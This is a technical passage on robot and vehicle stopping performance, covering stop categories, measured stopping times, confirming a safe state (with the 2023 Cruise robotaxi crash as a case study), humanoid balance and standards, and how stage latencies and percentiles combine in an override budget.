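| 1 | 32.9° in 0.75 s | 54.3° in 1.19 s | 37.8° in 0.80 s |
| 2 | 20.4° in 0.47 s | 41.4° in 1.04 s | 24.3° in 0.49 s |
| 3 | 21.5° in 0.48 s | 39.4° in 0.83 s | 27.0° in 0.54 s |

Axis 1 turns the whole arm about its base. At the full reach of 3.2 metres, the end of the arm sweeps about 1.8 metres in a category 0 stop and 3.0 metres in a category 1 stop. A designer who used the category 0 figure for a robot set to category 1 would place the safeguard more than a metre too close.

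*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) reports the average time a robot arm took to stop after a camera-based system detected someone in a high-risk zone. The system used the motors to hold the arm at its last position, and average stopping times were below 86 milliseconds, compared with the 400 milliseconds the researchers had allowed for a stop by power removal. The 400 milliseconds was an estimate and did not come from the same test. The researchers also calculated 86 milliseconds as the time to a collision, and they conclude that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time. An average over 20 zone changes can't guarantee that, because individual stops may have taken longer.

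The shorter stop may also be more dangerous. Schneider Electric's *Run-On Motions of the Robot for Risk Analysis* warns that when power fails, the brakes engage and the arm leaves its planned path. Each joint slows at its own rate, so a tool passing safely beside someone's head could swing towards it. In a category 1 stop, the controller slows the joints together, which keeps the tool closer to its path. An arm may also drop slightly before its brakes grip, and a gripper that needs power may drop its load.

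Category 1 stops have a different weakness because they need the motors and their controller to keep working. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* describes the controlled slowdown in one such stop as not safety-relevant, so safety depends on the later removal of power. According to an ABB *Product manual*, the IRC5 robot controller cuts drive power after about one second. If the motors failed to slow a tool moving at 1 m/s, it could travel about a metre before the power went off, and further while the brakes engaged. The override budget should include that case if a single fault could cause it.

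Category 2 allows the quickest restart because the motors keep power, but the machine stays still only as long as its control system keeps working.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

An emergency stop lets a person who sees danger stop the machine, usually by pressing a red button. It overrides the machine's other functions, has to be a category 0 or 1 stop, and stays in force until someone deliberately resets the button. Resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine.

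A safeguard, such as a light curtain or a scanner, triggers a protective stop when someone enters a protected area. The stop can be category 2, and in some installations the machine resumes automatically once the area is clear. In the override chain, the protective stop is part of the automatic path, while the emergency stop is part of the human path.

An emergency stop and a protective stop may be physically identical. An ABB *Safety manual for robot* describes separate inputs for each, and the installer can choose category 0 or 1 for both. The log therefore has to record which input caused a stop and which category the controller used. If an emergency stop uses category 0 and a protective stop uses category 1, their stopping times belong in separate budgets.

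The 2025 edition of the robot standard also requires a safety function for the normal stop, such as the one used at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that this stop should itself be safe and should not unintentionally release the load. An operator who uses it in an emergency may get a slower stop, because it is designed for orderly shutdown.

### How robot makers measure a stop

ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots before their installation in a cell, has long required makers to publish stopping times and distances. The measurements use about 33, 66 and 100 percent of maximum speed, load and extension, which gives 27 combinations for one joint.

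The direction of movement also matters. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* measures the base as it turns horizontally, and the shoulder and elbow as they move downward, when gravity works against braking. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, part of the manual for the Elite EC66 arm, reports that at full reach, with a 6-kilogram load and a joint speed of 180 degrees per second, the base stopped within 12 degrees and 0.21 seconds, while the shoulder, moving downward, needed 34 degrees and 0.50 seconds.

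Published figures can still understate stopping times and distances on a factory floor. Makers usually measure with one axis moving at a time, but ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for the CRB 1300 arm notes that stopping can take longer when several axes move together. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* gives average rather than worst-case figures for category 0 stops, based on tests and simulation. Where the calculation has to allow for a single failure, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* advises adding 500 milliseconds and assuming that each axis runs until it hits its mechanical end stop.

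Measurements also end at different points. Standard Bots gives 600 milliseconds for an emergency stop, but that is the time until the power is off, when an arm may still be moving. An override budget has to include the time until the joints stop moving.

The 2025 edition narrows the measuring requirement of the 2011 edition, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The old Annex B applied to all robots, but its replacement, Annex H, applies only to robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance. Makers of those robots must now measure category 2 stops too. The instruction handbook must also give response times for the robot's safety functions.

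A limiting function lets the user set a maximum stopping time or distance, and the robot keeps its speed low enough to stay within it. This is more useful for a budget than a table of past tests, because the limit still applies when the program changes. But the limit is reliable only if the robot's information about its load and brakes is accurate. If someone enters a payload of 5 kilograms and the gripper holds 10, the robot may move too fast to stop within the limit.

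Older figures will remain in use for some time. European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). ABB updated a stopping-distance document in June 2026, but the description in ABB's library still refers to Annex B.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms, so it doesn't cover how far the warehouse robot rolls before stopping. An arm mounted on a cart therefore needs a separate test for the cart.

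For a final check, engineers can stop the installed robot during its real program, at the moments when it is fastest, most heavily loaded or reaching furthest. They need to measure stopping distance and stopping time separately. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a UR10e arm with a touch-sensitive skin took a median of 0.22 seconds to stop after it detected a contact, but travelled only 1.5 centimetres. An arm that slowed evenly from 400 mm/s, the lower of the two test speeds, would have travelled 4.4 centimetres in that time. The UR10e probably lost most of its speed early, partly because of the collision.

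### What changes in service

The figures for a new machine on a clean, level floor won't hold for its whole working life. The next table applies some plausible changes to the warehouse robot at 2 m/s, with the same delays as before:

| Condition | Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Stopping time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, level and dry | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Brakes 20 percent weaker | 3.2 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
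| Downhill ramp with a 5 percent slope | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Load that raises total mass by half | 2.7 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| The same load on the same ramp | 2.2 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Wet floor, tyre grip of 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

The ramp adds 7 centimetres to the empty robot's stopping distance and 17 to the loaded robot's, because gravity reduces both robots' deceleration by the same amount and the loaded robot decelerates less to begin with. Testing the ramp and the load separately would miss this interaction.

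The effect of a load depends on what limits the braking. If the brakes are the limit, the same force has to slow more mass. If the tyres are about to slide, the extra weight presses them harder against the floor, so the deceleration barely changes. A tall load may require gentler braking to keep the robot from tipping over. Worn or dusty tyres grip less, and on a wet road a worn tread can't clear the water.

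Load affects arms in a similar way, but *Technical data* for one Yaskawa arm states that the arm's category 1 stop doesn't depend on load or position. This is possible when the motors have spare torque and the controller follows a fixed deceleration profile. Yaskawa's category 0 stops rely on brakes, and ABB warns that the stopping distance on its own arms varies with the individual brakes and joint friction.

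Heat can weaken both methods. Friction brakes may lose grip as they get hot, and a drive may reduce the current to protect an overheated motor. A test at the start of a shift would miss both effects, so engineers should repeat it after several hours of normal work.

Category 0 stops also wear down the brakes they depend on. Schneider Electric warns that a robot's holding brake can withstand only a limited number of these stops and that designers must plan for it to fail. Yaskawa recommends checking stopping distance every year. A busy site may need to check more often, but every full-speed test adds wear. Logging deceleration during ordinary stops can show a decline in the motors or tyres without extra tests, but it won't test a holding brake that engages only after the machine has stopped.

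Small changes in braking can greatly increase the distance required between a person and a robot. A worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) raises it from 1.90 to 2.86 metres, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. The paper also notes that maintenance or a change of settings can alter stopping performance without anyone reviewing the safety case. New tyres, a heavier gripper or a software update that softens braking should each trigger a new stopping test.

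### Fast control cycles and slow stops

China's first national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027 and include limits on control timing. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot must update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. The standards also recommend that each joint adjust its motor at least every millisecond.

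If a stop command just misses each of these cycles, it waits about 5 + 20 + 1 = 26 milliseconds. At a walking speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 1.3 centimetres in that time. If it can slow down by 0.5 m/s each second without falling, it then needs another second and another 25 centimetres to stop. Making every cycle twice as fast would shorten the stopping distance by less than a centimetre.

The cycle time determines how soon the motors receive new instructions, but the robot's motor strength, foot grip and balance limit how hard it can brake. Fast cycles help with balance, and E Lei, who leads standards work at the centre that drafted the motion-control part, told Beijing Daily that a humanoid with fewer than 200 updates a second can hardly move. The newspaper's account gives no limit on stopping time or distance.

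*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives 5 to 10 decisions a second as a typical rate for a robot's learned model. If a stop command had to wait for the model's next decision, a robot that met all three limits could still lose up to 200 milliseconds.

The standards also recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people, which may do more to shorten a stop. This is half the 1 m/s that a humanoid must be able to reach on level ground. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter if the deceleration stays the same. A humanoid's deceleration may change, however, because its stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, as Ding and colleagues note.

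## Confirming that the machine is safe

The last stage runs from t6, when the wheels stop, to t7, when a measurement has shown that the machine reached a safe state and stayed in it. An acknowledgement of the stop command or a speed reading of zero can easily be mistaken for that proof, but both come earlier.

Whether a machine is in a safe state depends on the danger to people. A stationary arm that is crushing someone is not safe, while a robot slowly backing away from the only person nearby may be. An acknowledgement doesn't confirm a safe state, because it can arrive while the machine is still at full speed. Zero speed is not enough either, because it describes the machine's motion at only one instant. A swinging load has zero speed at the end of every swing, and a robot stopped on a ramp may start moving again if its motors lose power.

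### A test with four parts

A usable test for a confirmed safe state has four parts:

- **A physical condition** that describes the danger in numbers. For the warehouse robot, it could be that the robot stays within a 5 mm window and touches nobody.
- **An independent measurement** from a sensor that the stop itself doesn't depend on. If the wheels lock on a wet floor, the wheel encoders read zero while the robot slides, but a ceiling camera can still detect the movement.
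- **A holding time** during which the condition has to stay true without a break. If the robot moves, the count starts again.
- **No restart without a deliberate reset** by a person who can see the whole danger area.

The window and the holding time determine the slowest drift the test can detect. With a 5 mm window and a 0.3-second hold, this is 5 / 0.3, or about 17 mm/s. A robot creeping down a ramp at 10 mm/s would pass the test and reach a worker half a metre away 50 seconds later, so monitoring has to continue after t7.

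The hold also has to outlast any old block of movements that the planner could still release, unless the controller rejects such blocks. Rejecting them is usually better, because any time added to the hold is subtracted from the margin.

Ding and colleagues specify two separate actions to reset their humanoid work cell. Someone first clears the area or releases the stop button, then acknowledges the stop on a control panel.

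### Three machines that have stopped

The same test leads to different conditions for different machines:

| | Arm holding a load | Car stopped in a live lane | Robot pressing on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The arm is still, and the load rests on a support or nobody is under it | The car is still, nobody is under or against it, and approaching traffic can stop or pass | The contact force is near zero, and the person has room to get out |
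| Measurement | A scale in the support, or a scanner covering the floor below | Cameras around and under the car, with a person checking the pictures | A force sensor, and a person looking at the point of contact |
| Hold | Until someone secures the load | Until the car or the traffic has gone | Until the person is clear |
| Reset | After a check of the grip | After a check around and under the car | After a check on the person |

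A robot arm can pass any standstill test while its grip is failing. A vacuum gripper that starts with twice the force it needs and loses 2 percent of that initial force every minute will drop its load after 25 minutes. A load dropped from 1.5 metres hits the floor at 5.4 m/s. A closed gripper doesn't prove a secure hold either, as Gao and colleagues note, so the test has to check the load itself.

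The car is still in danger from other vehicles. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 101 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 18 m/s. Moving the car to the roadside would remove that danger, but it could kill someone lying under the car.

A robot that is pressing on a person has to back off to become safe. If it is pressing with 150 newtons and each millimetre of movement changes the force by 20 newtons, it has to back off by 7.5 mm. Motor current is a poor measure of this force, because once the brakes lock the joints, the current can fall to zero while the arm presses as hard as before. A force sensor at the wrist can't measure the force if the robot's elbow is pinning the person.

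### How machines check themselves

Machines run several automatic checks on their stopping equipment. Each check covers one part of the condition and can miss the rest.

**Contactor feedback** checks that the power is off. A contactor is a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. Safety circuits often use two in series, so that either can cut the power. Each has an auxiliary contact linked mechanically to the main ones. If the main contacts weld, the auxiliary contact can't return to its resting position, and the controller prevents the machine from restarting. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example in which a pair of monitored contactors has a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure in 690 million hours.

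This check can't detect a raised arm sinking after the power goes off, or a cart rolling downhill. It also works only when the contactors switch. If a machine runs for three months without a stop, a welded contact can go unnoticed that whole time, leaving only the other contactor able to cut the power.

**Standstill monitoring** checks that a powered machine isn't moving. The drive cuts the power if the motor moves outside a small position window. On a vertical axis, the load may then drop by about 5 cm if the brake takes 0.1 seconds to engage. The check doesn't detect movement that doesn't turn the motor, such as a part slipping out of the gripper or a joint turning after its coupling has broken.

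A brake test checks that the brake can hold. The controller applies the brake, drives the motor against it with a set torque, and looks for movement. The torque should exceed what the heaviest load would produce. A brake that passes this static test can still be too weak to stop a moving arm, because the heat from stopping can weaken it. If the test runs once per eight-hour shift, a brake that fails at a random moment goes undetected for four hours on average.

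None of these checks can detect a person. A machine could pass all three while standing on someone's leg.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco intersection and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to analyze the crash and published the analysis (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined that analysis with a law firm's accompanying investigation. The times below count from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

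| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane. This is the last moment at which braking could avoid hitting her |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
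| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the taxi's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi's video and sound. It is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The taxi stood still for 0.05 seconds. A speed log would show a stop at 1.78 seconds, so a test that required only zero speed as proof of safety would have passed the taxi.

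After a collision, the software chose a response based on what the taxi had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, it misjudged the collision. The right response was to make an emergency stop and stay there, whereas a side impact called for stopping at the edge of the outermost lane, away from traffic. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

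Exponent identified the false side impact as the root cause of the second movement. The software's estimate of the pedestrian's position didn't match where she was, partly because the car's own body blocked its laser sensors at close range. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them.

A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which by Exponent's account met the location requirement for the manoeuvre. But the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a valid place to stop, and the taxi set off to find a better one.

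Exponent found no hardware or software breakdown that caused the crash, so checks for broken parts would not have prevented the second movement. A check on wheel speeds eventually stopped the taxi, but it wasn't designed to detect a trapped person. Koopman writes that the taxi could otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent says the taxi stopped immediately in response to the wheel-speed mismatch, but stopping took 3 seconds. From 7.7 mph, the taxi slowed at an average of at most 1.1 m/s², far more gently than it braked before the first stop.

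A holding time alone would have changed little, because the taxi could have waited 0.3 seconds and then pulled over. The safe-state condition also needed to include the person, and the taxi needed to require a deliberate reset before it could move again. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation among the ways to avoid the dragging.

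Remote staff connected within 5 seconds, and an internal interviewer's notes record that one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. Waiting for their answer would have blocked a city lane for perhaps a minute. Waiting would also be safe if the connection failed, because the taxi would stay where it was. The choice would be harder on a motorway, where a stationary car is in much greater danger. But a car that has made contact with a person and can't establish where they are has no good basis for moving.

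Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its remedy was an update to the collision detection software, and it said the taxi would have remained stationary with the new version. The report doesn't mention a requirement for human confirmation, so a different misjudgement could still have set a taxi moving. Cruise later ceased operations. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

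### Safety and recovery need separate clocks

Pulling over can protect the people in and around the car, and it also clears the road for traffic. Cruise's taxi began clearing the road before anyone had confirmed that the pedestrian was safe.

The taxi had still not reached a safe state at 8.8 seconds, because a rear tyre was resting on her leg. The override ended only when rescuers had freed her. Returning the taxi to service was a separate task with no urgent deadline.

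The same separation applies to robots. Gao and colleagues distinguish recovery, safe termination and human assistance as different responses to a failed task. If a gripper closes without securing a cup, the robot may be safe even though its task has failed. It can try again, stop for good or ask for help, but it should do so only after t7.

A test should therefore record the time to a confirmed safe state and the time to resume work as two separate results. Suppose one robot becomes safe in 2 seconds and needs 10 minutes to restart, while another becomes safe in 3 seconds and restarts in 20 seconds. If the robots work in an aisle where they must be safe within 2.4 seconds, only the first is acceptable, but the second would get the better score if both times were combined into one "recovery time".

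### Robots that need power to stand still

A two-legged robot can't rely on cutting the power to reach a safe state. Ding and colleagues call its standstill an active safe state because it lasts only while the balance controller, sensors and motors keep working. Prather and Keller (2025) warn that a humanoid may still fall over with every joint braked and unpowered, in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE.

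They give the average humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. A rigid rod of that height, tilted 1 degree past its balance point, reaches only 1.4 degrees after 0.3 seconds, but 10 degrees after one second. If it falls all the way, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A robot that has begun to topple could therefore look almost still during the warehouse's 0.3-second test. If its joints are locked, its joint encoders will show no movement throughout the fall.

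For a humanoid, the safe-state condition has to cover body tilt, tilt rate and the forces under both feet, and it should hold for at least a second or two. Passing the test shows that the robot is balanced at that moment. A flat battery or a push can end the safe state later, so the robot has to keep checking its balance, and people still need to stay out of the area where it could fall.

**Step phase.** With both feet on the ground, a humanoid can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. A simple model of balance gives the point where the foot must land for the robot to come to rest:

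distance ahead of the centre of mass = speed × √(height of the centre of mass / g)

To stop from 0.5 m/s, a walking robot with a centre of mass 0.8 metres high has to step about 14 cm ahead of that centre. From 1 m/s, it has to step about 29 cm ahead. If a person's foot or a box is in that spot, the robot may have no safe place to step. Tests have to trigger the stop at many points in the stride, and the budget has to use the slowest result.

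Braking too hard can also push the robot beyond what its balance controller can correct, as Ding and colleagues point out. The robot may have to swing its arms or lean to stay upright, and Prather and Keller warn that these movements can create new hazards for anyone nearby.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position and movement. Their emergency stop hands control to a fallback controller, which brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. A state is "stoppable" if the robot is likely enough to reach that stance without a fall, a collision or a joint moving past its limit. If the estimate drops too low, the monitor triggers the stop before the robot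 loses the ability to stop safely.

The researchers had a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it and put it down. They recorded the robot's state at many moments, recreated each state in a simulator and ran the fallback controller from there. They then labeled each state safe or unsafe based on the outcome.

Most states are easy to classify, so sampling evenly wastes simulations. Their method, PRISM, trains a first monitor, finds where it makes large errors, samples those parts of new recordings more densely, and trains again. The table compares it with even sampling:

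| Setting | Sampling | Training states | Safe states identified (%) | Unsafe states identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | PRISM | 7,339 | 94.3 | 87.9 |
| Simulated robot | Even | 7,212 | 96.4 | 78.3 |
| Simulated robot | Even | 12,564 | 94.8 | 89.2 |
| Real robot | PRISM | 4,099 | 70.0 | 94.1 |
| Real robot | Even | 4,169 | 82.2 | 88.7 |
| Real robot | Even | 6,820 | 77.3 | 93.3 |

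In simulation, PRISM missed 12.1 percent of unsafe states, compared with 21.7 percent for even sampling with about the same amount of data. It came close to the larger data set's accuracy with about 40 percent fewer states. On recordings from the real robot, it missed 5.9 percent of unsafe states but flagged 30 percent of safe ones as unsafe. A monitor that acted on every flag would often interrupt the robot when it was safe.

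These results are more informative about collisions than about falls. Sun and colleagues note that in the unsafe simulated stops, the upper body typically hit something while the legs stayed still. The monitor rated picking up and putting down as the risky phases and steady walking as safe. The study therefore offers little evidence on stopping in mid-step. The labels for the real robot's recordings came from simulated stops, so the percentages are not success rates for physical stops.

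Floor friction also affects how reliably the monitor works. When the researchers increased friction in the simulator beyond the usual range, the share of unsafe states that the monitor identified fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent. On a grippy floor, a sudden stop can tip the robot over the edge of its feet instead of letting it slide slightly. A new floor covering could therefore make the monitor less reliable even if the robot stays the same.

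At its most cautious setting, the monitor identified 99.38 percent of unsafe states in simulation, but only 62 percent of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99 percent meets the requirements of SIL 2, a safety integrity level in the functional safety standards. The 99 percent figure resembles the SIL 2 limit for rarely used safety functions, which may fail at most once in every 100 demands.

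A monitor that runs all the time must meet a much stricter limit of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.62 percent of them, it would miss one about every 160 hours. That rate is about 6,000 times the limit, although not every miss would hurt someone. The standards also require evidence about hardware faults and the development process, which can't be obtained from a test score.

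Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, are more cautious in their later paper, where they say that a learned monitor can reduce the remaining risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable argument. Prather and Keller explain that the usual method, which relies on failure rates per hour, suits parts that break at random. It fits balancing robots poorly because the success of a balancing movement depends on the robot's state and surroundings, and a robot can fall even when every part is working.

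The monitor is still useful for design. If it shows that a robot can't stop safely while reaching over a conveyor, engineers can move the conveyor, slow the reach or keep people away during that phase. But the monitor shouldn't be able to block a person's stop command. Sun and colleagues suggest handling states outside the safe range with a second controller that first brings the robot back to a state from which it can stop.

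### Kneeling instead of standing

A humanoid can also lower itself until it no longer needs to balance. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026).

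Kneeling brings the centre of mass closer to the floor and can give the robot a wider base. Halving the height of the centre of mass halves the energy of a fall. If the kneeling pose is stable with the motors off, the robot can cut its power, and its safe state no longer depends on software.

Kneeling requires a working balance controller. After the robot has stopped walking, lowering its body by 0.4 metres at 0.5 m/s takes another 0.8 seconds. During that time, its knees could crush a person's foot, and a load in its hands could tip it forward. Kneeling may also be impossible on stairs. A budget can treat standing still and kneeling as two confirmed states with separate deadlines. The deadline for standing still depends on the danger of a collision, and the deadline for kneeling depends on how long people can stay clear of a possible fall.

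### Standards for balancing robots

No published international safety standard yet specifies how an industrial humanoid should stop. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the industrial robot standard doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and the personal care robot standard doesn't cover industrial sites. Prather and Keller found one American standard, R15.08-1, that doesn't exclude legged robots, but its stability rules cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base. They also found no standard test methods for safety functions that depend on balance.

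ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so it must pass further stages before publication. DIN, the German standards body, gives January 2026 as the start of a parallel European project.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will deal with integrating the robots into workplaces.

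Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to produce these standards by 2028. Xinhua also reports that China's industry ministry announced a consultation on 2 December 2026 on proposed projects for mandatory humanoid standards, including mechanical and electrical safety. These are proposals to write standards, so they don't yet give engineers a stopping test.

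## Combining the stages into one budget

In a single run, the total time is exactly the sum of the stage times. But a team usually takes the sensor's response time from a data sheet, tests the radio link and the brakes on different days, and times its operators in a simulator. Whether the sum of these separate figures is a safe limit depends on how the stages connect and what kind of figure each one is.

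### Overlapping and parallel stages

If a supervisor needs 1.2 seconds to understand an alarm and 0.4 seconds to reach the button, but starts reaching 0.3 seconds before fully understanding the alarm, the two steps take 1.3 seconds together. Adding the separate measurements would give 1.6 seconds, which is safe but 0.3 seconds longer than necessary.

When steps run in parallel, their combined time is that of the slowest step if the next step needs all their results, or that of the fastest if it needs only one. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe Autoware, an open-source driving program in which one branch works out where the car is while another tracks the objects around it. Planning needs both results, so it has to wait for the slower branch. When a machine has both an automatic and a human override path,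 either can stop it, so the time is that of the faster path.

The average times of parallel branches can understate how long a planner waits for all of them to finish. Suppose two branches each take either 50 or 150 milliseconds, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each branch averages 100 milliseconds, but a planner that needs both waits 125 milliseconds on average, because at least one branch takes 150 milliseconds in three out of four runs.

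A sum can also leave out a stage that nobody logged. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out that a timer that starts when the robot's computer receives an image misses the camera and image-readout delays, which cause the controller to always act on a slightly outdated view of the robot. The paper estimates those delays separately and adds them to the timeline.

### Waiting for the next cycle

Most control programs run at fixed intervals, so new information often has to wait until the next program in the chain starts. Suppose a robot's stopping software has three programs:

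| Program | Runs every (ms) | Longest time to produce a result (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 40 | 10 |
| Detector | 100 | 60 |
| Brake control | 20 | 5 |

In the worst case, a worker steps out just after the camera program has taken its reading. The next reading comes 40 milliseconds later and takes 10 to process. The result just misses the start of a detector run, so it waits 100 milliseconds for the next one, which takes 60. The brake program adds up to 20 milliseconds of waiting and 5 of processing. The total is 235 milliseconds, of which 160 is waiting. Running the detector every 60 milliseconds instead of every 100 would save 40 milliseconds without a faster processor, slightly more than the 37.5 saved by halving all three processing times.

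The *maximum reaction time* is the longest time from an outside event to the first response that takes it into account. *End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2024) explains the calculation used here, which adds each program's longest interval between runs to its longest response time. The result is an upper limit, and the real maximum may be lower if the programs' schedules never let these longest times occur together.

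*Maximum data age* is the longest time, for the same chain, from reading a value to the last moment the machine still acts on it. Günzel and colleagues proved in earlier work that the two maximums are always equal. Until the machine responds to the worker, it is acting on data from before the worker appeared. If the worker appears immediately after a reading, that reading ages for exactly as long as the response takes. A team can therefore look for long delays by logging data age during ordinary work, without staging a hazard each time.

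When the clock starts matters as much here as it does for sensors. In an example with three programs, Günzel and colleagues calculate a maximum reaction time of 17 time units. If the clock starts only when the first program reads the event, the maximum is 11, because this leaves out a wait of up to 6 units before that read.

They also prove that engineers can split a chain into parts, find each part's maximum reaction time and add the results to get a safe upper limit. This justifies adding worst-case stage times from different suppliers, but only if every part includes the wait before its first program reads its input.

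Some delays appear only when a program runs faster than usual. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a sensor program runs every 2 time units, a response program runs every 6, and an unrelated third program shares the processor. When every program takes its longest time, the maximum reaction time is 8 units. If the unrelated program once finishes early, the response program also starts early and misses the sensor's newer readings. Those readings wait until the response program runs again, and the maximum rises to 12. A test that slows every program may therefore miss the longest total. Zhu and colleagues prevent the increase by fixing in advance which run of the sensor program each response must use.

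Queues also add delay. If a detector processes its messages in order, a new camera image has to wait behind the old ones. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), which covers a widely used software framework for robots, reports a proof that a queue length of one at the right point in the chain, where new data overwrites old data, minimises this delay.

### Averages add, but percentiles don't

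The average total time is the sum of the average stage times, whether or not the stages are independent, but percentiles generally don't add this way. Suppose a radio link and a supervisor each take 0.5 seconds in 96 percent of runs and 3 seconds in the other 4 percent. The 95th percentile is 0.5 seconds for each, and these add up to 1 second. But if the slow runs are independent, at least one stage is slow in 7.8 percent of runs, so the 95th percentile of the total is 3.5 seconds.

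There is a safe way to combine percentiles. Give each stage an allotment, and let ε be the probability that the stage exceeds it. The total can exceed the summed allotments only if at least one stage exceeds its own, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(total > sum of allotments) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

This holds however the stages depend on each other. If five stages each stay within their allotments 95 percent of the time, the total is guaranteed to stay within the sum of the allotments in only 75 percent of runs. The other 25 percent could all exceed it. In 100 runs, for example, one stage could be very slow in runs 1 to 5, another in runs 6 to 10, and so on, until 25 runs are too long.

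To guarantee that at least 95 percent of overrides finish within the budget, a team could add up the 99th percentile times for the five stages. It could also divide the allowed 5 percent of overruns unequally, with 3 percent for the operator and 0.5 percent for each of the four machine stages. That usually gives a shorter total, because an operator's slowest times are much longer than a radio link's.

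The limit may be far higher than necessary. The next table assumes five stages whose durations each average 0.2 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, in which longer times are increasingly rare.

| Assumption about the stages | Total that covers 95 percent of runs (s) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.83 |
| All slow in the same runs | 3.00 |
| Worst possible relation | 3.99 |
| Safe limit from adding 99th percentiles | 4.61 |

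The five 95th percentiles also add up to 3.00 seconds. That sum is too high if the stages are independent and too low in the worst case.

The 3.99 comes from a method in *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (Blanchet, Lam and colleagues, 2020). The method averages each stage's times over a range of percentiles, rather than taking a single percentile, and chooses the ranges that give the lowest safe total. The result is exact for any two stages, and for more stages when longer times become steadily rarer beyond the chosen percentile, as they do here. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that assuming nothing about how the stages' times are related can be very conservative. The assumption makes sense when a team has tested each stage separately and has no record of how the times vary together.

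### When one cause slows several stages

Stages often slow down together because they share a processor, a network or a person. Blass, Hamann and colleagues tested this in *Automatic Latency Management for ROS 2*, using a small wheeled robot that patrolled between two points while tracking objects in a video. The tracking was unrelated to steering, but both used the same processor. As the number of tracked objects increased, the share of steering responses that took more than 80 milliseconds rose from 4 to 10 and then 16 percent under Linux's standard scheduler. In the most extreme cases, the extra load added more than 25 milliseconds.

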